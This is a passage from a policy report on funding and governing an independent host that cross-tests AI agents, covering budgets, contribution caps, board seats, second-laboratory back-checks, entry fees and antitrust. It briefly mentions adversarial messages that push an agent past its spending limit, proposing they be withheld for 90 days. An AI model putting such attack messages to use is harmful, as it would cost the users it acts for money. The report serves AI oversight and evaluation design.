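A government can fund tests that embarrass every developer, but it may want its own country's developers to win. The AI Agent Standards Initiative at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, aims to cement American dominance "at the technological frontier", as quoted in *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026). A Chinese or European developer would have good reason to doubt the neutrality of a host that depended on such a programme.

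A levy prevents a developer from cutting off its payments after a bad result, but it takes time to set up. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits, but that the audits won't begin until 2028. A levy for cross-testing would also need a fee formula and an administrator. Even then, one country's levy couldn't be charged to a developer that did no business there.

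The mixture looks most practical, because fees could pay for the first tests while governments arranged their grants. It would also be the hardest to negotiate, since each payer would have an incentive to contribute little and leave the rest to the others.

### What happens to the budget if a payer leaves

Suppose the hypothetical host has eight members, a yearly budget of $12 million and a reserve of the same size. With equal fees, the host would lose $1.5 million a year if one member left. If fees depended on revenue and the largest member paid 35% of the total, losing that member would cost the host $4.2 million a year. The table also shows the effect of replacing half the fees with a grant from one government. It assumes that nobody replaces the lost money, spending stays the same and the reserve earns no interest.

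| Who pays? | Who leaves? | Yearly gap | How long the reserve covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members only, equal fees | One member | $1.5 million | 8 years |
| Members only, fees by revenue | The largest member | $4.2 million | 2.9 years |
| Half public, equal fees | One member | $0.75 million | 16 years |
| Half public, fees by revenue | The largest member | $2.1 million | 5.7 years |
| Half public, any fees | The government | $6 million | 2 years |

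Public money halves the funding gap that any one company can cause by leaving, but it also makes the government the largest payer, whose departure would do more damage than losing the largest member in any of these cases. If three governments paid $2 million each instead, the reserve would last six years after one of them left.

If one of the eight developers left, the host would have 21 pairs to test instead of 28 and would spend about $0.95 million less on computing. That saving would cover almost two-thirds of the lost fees if all members paid equally, but less than a quarter if the member paying 35% of the fees left.

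But several members might leave together, especially after a report that criticised all of them. If a host relied entirely on fees and all eight members left, its reserve would last a year.

The host also needs to fund its reserve. A 10% surcharge on fees would take ten years to raise $12 million. A one-off gift from a foundation would be much faster, and it would give the foundation less influence than a yearly grant because the host wouldn't depend on renewal.

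### Limits on each payer's share, and payment in advance

These figures suggest capping any one payer's contribution, perhaps at 15% of the budget. The largest member in the example would then pay $1.8 million instead of $4.2 million, and if it left, the reserve could replace its payments for almost seven years. The cap should apply to governments and donors too. CableLabs could lose a lot of its income if one big operator left, and SONIC Labs relied on a single government.

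A cap shifts costs from the largest developer to smaller ones. If the other seven members made up the shortfall, they would pay a total of $10.2 million instead of $7.8 million, or 31% more. Two governments could instead cover the $2.4 million shortfall with $1.2 million each and stay under the cap. A 15% cap also requires at least seven payers, so a host that began with four developers would need a higher cap at first.

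Members should also commit for several years and pay in advance. A member that had paid $4.5 million for three years couldn't cut the host's income in the second year because it disliked a report in the first. Meta's Oversight Board has similar protection between payments. The host could reduce pressure at renewal by staggering the renewal dates, so that only two or three members' commitments ended in any year.

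If developers pay three years' fees in advance, they lose a legitimate way to discipline a host that does poor work. A separate trust could hold the money and release each year's share after outside experts had reviewed the quality of the tests. The experts would have to ignore whether the findings pleased the members. Kalkar and colleagues also want a fund's rules on refunds and insolvency settled in advance, which should make developers more willing to pay early. Start-ups could pay yearly, since losing one small fee would hardly affect the host.

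### Control of the board, the tests and the reports

Developers should have a minority of the seats on the host's board. Kalkar and colleagues would give companies no seats on a fund's board, while factory owners hold a third of the seats on Bangladesh's RMG Sustainability Council. A host needs developers to cooperate voluntarily, so giving them a few seats is a reasonable concession. A nine-member board might have two members from developers and seven from business users, consumer groups, insurers and universities.

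But someone has to choose those seven people, and the people chosen may be less independent than they look. A university researcher might want a job with a developer, and a consumer group might depend on a developer's donations. Members may also know so little about AI agents that they follow the two developers' advice. Disclosure rules, fixed terms and a budget for outside technical advice would help. So would a safeguard that Kalkar and colleagues describe at the Oversight Board, where a separate group of trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract.

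Payers shouldn't control the test plans or publication either. This rule has to bind both companies and governments, as the limits on publication at the University of New Hampshire's laboratory, OpenAI and the US government's testing centre show. The host's staff could publish a draft plan, invite comments and decide on the final version themselves. They would publish every result for agents already on sale, including the failures. A developer could ask them to remove a trade secret, but an arbitrator would decide, and the report would show where anything had been removed. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend a protected channel for assessors to report attempted interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

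Publishing full test results could help attackers. For example, a report might include a message that makes a particular agent exceed its spending limit. The host could publish the failure rate immediately and withhold the message for 90 days to give the developer time to fix the problem.

It could also discourage developers from bringing agents before they are finished, when problems are easiest to fix. The host could test unfinished agents privately against agents already on sale. A developer might use private tests to practise for the public ones, so the host would have to vary the tasks.

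### Back-checks by a second laboratory

A second laboratory should repeat a random tenth of the test rounds. Such back-checks were part of the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful. In the hypothetical budget, repeating 25 rounds would cost about $375,000 in computing and leave $625,000 for staff and other expenses.

The two laboratories won't get identical results, even if both are honest. If an agent fails 10% of the time and each laboratory does 100 runs, their measured failure rates could differ by eight percentage points by chance. With 1,500 runs each, a gap of more than about two points would be unusual. The second laboratory should also judge who was at fault in some of the host's original runs, without seeing the host's verdict.

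More seriously, Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the second laboratory may share the first one's blind spots. In their model, if the errors of AI judges have a correlation of 0.5, any number of judges is worth no more than two independent ones. In a study they cite, nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, so using models from different developers may not be enough. Human investigators should therefore check a sample of the verdicts. An ordinary program can answer simple questions, such as whether an agent exceeded its spending limit.

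A suitable second laboratory may be hard to find, because few organisations can do this work and many of them already have ties to developers. The board should choose the laboratory, because the host's managers would have a reason to prefer a friendly one. As in Gujarat, the second laboratory shouldn't compete for the work it checks, since a competitor could gain from finding mistakes.

### Entry fees

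A start-up should pay a small fee based on its revenue. The objection is that a ninth developer would add eight pairs to test, which would cost about $1.1 million a year in computing alone at the prices and update rates above.

If the newcomer paid all of this, it would also be paying to test members' agents, since each of the eight pairs includes one. Charging for added pairs would also favour whoever joined first, since the first developer adds no pairs and the ninth adds eight. Testing a newcomer with three members chosen at random would be cheaper, at about $400,000 a year, and the host could add the other pairs if the newcomer's agent became widely used.

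Low fees could also attract dozens of nearly identical agents built on the same model. The host could test one of them fully and check the others briefly. It would need published criteria for what counts as a copy, because members would be tempted to call a serious competitor one.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that jointly fund a test could use it to exclude rivals. One competition expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert views on safety cooperation, warns of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Low entry fees and a board that developers don't control would reduce this risk.

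When competitors agree to fix prices or restrict output, US courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. For most other agreements, courts compare the benefits to competition with the harms. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks most forms of safety cooperation, including joint testing, would probably survive that comparison. A 1993 law on joint research lets participants who notify the authorities limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. If an excluded start-up proved it had lost $8 million, the host and its members would owe $8 million instead of $24 million. The host's $12 million reserve could cover only the smaller sum.

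The host would take a bigger legal risk if it tried to control when developers release their agents. Felstead discusses a proposal in which developers use the same auditor and all promise to pause some of their work if any one developer's model fails. A court might see this as an illegal restriction of output, because one company's failure would hold back its competitors. A cross-testing host can avoid the problem by publishing its findings and letting each developer decide what to do. It should also keep each developer's release dates and pricing plans from the others, since Felstead warns that sharing these could help companies coordinate.

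Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety work. Some smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", but also reports that current and former officials think existing law leaves room for genuine safety cooperation. A host that only tested agents and published the results would probably not need an exemption.

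The host could ask the Justice Department in advance whether the department would object. The department reopened its programme for such requests in July 2026, but the following month it withdrew a letter from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). A favourable letter might therefore not last, and it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. A lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

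### Developers that withhold their agents

Even if a cap kept its fee small, the largest developer could threaten to make the tests much less useful by withdrawing its agent, which money can't replace. If one of eight developers leaves, the host loses seven of its 28 pairs, but the effect on users could be much larger. If copies of that developer's agent make up 40% of all agents in use and agents meet at random, 64% of meetings between two agents involve at least one of those copies.

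A host can't keep a former member's agent if it runs on the developer's own servers, whereas the University of New Hampshire's laboratory can keep a former member's equipment. The host's membership contract could require each developer to keep a version available for 18 months after leaving, but enforcing the contract in court might take longer than 18 months.

Once an agent is on sale, the host could buy access to it, much as Stiftung Warentest buys products in shops. If the developer closed the account, the host could name the developer in a published list of those that had refused to take part. Buyers might draw the same conclusion as they do from a missing certificate, provided that most other developers had joined.

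Organisations that control access to customers could apply more pressure. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies whose agents share an environment should make joint testing compulsory for all participants. An online marketplace could, for example, admit only purchasing agents that had completed the host's tests. This would work less well if a developer owned the marketplace, since the developer could use the rule to keep out competitors.

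Kalkar and colleagues point out that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for an independent review and can choose the reviewer. With a similar power over AI, a regulator could order a developer to submit its agent to the host and pay for the tests. A developer based abroad could avoid the order by leaving the market in the regulator's country, but the larger the market, the more expensive leaving would be.
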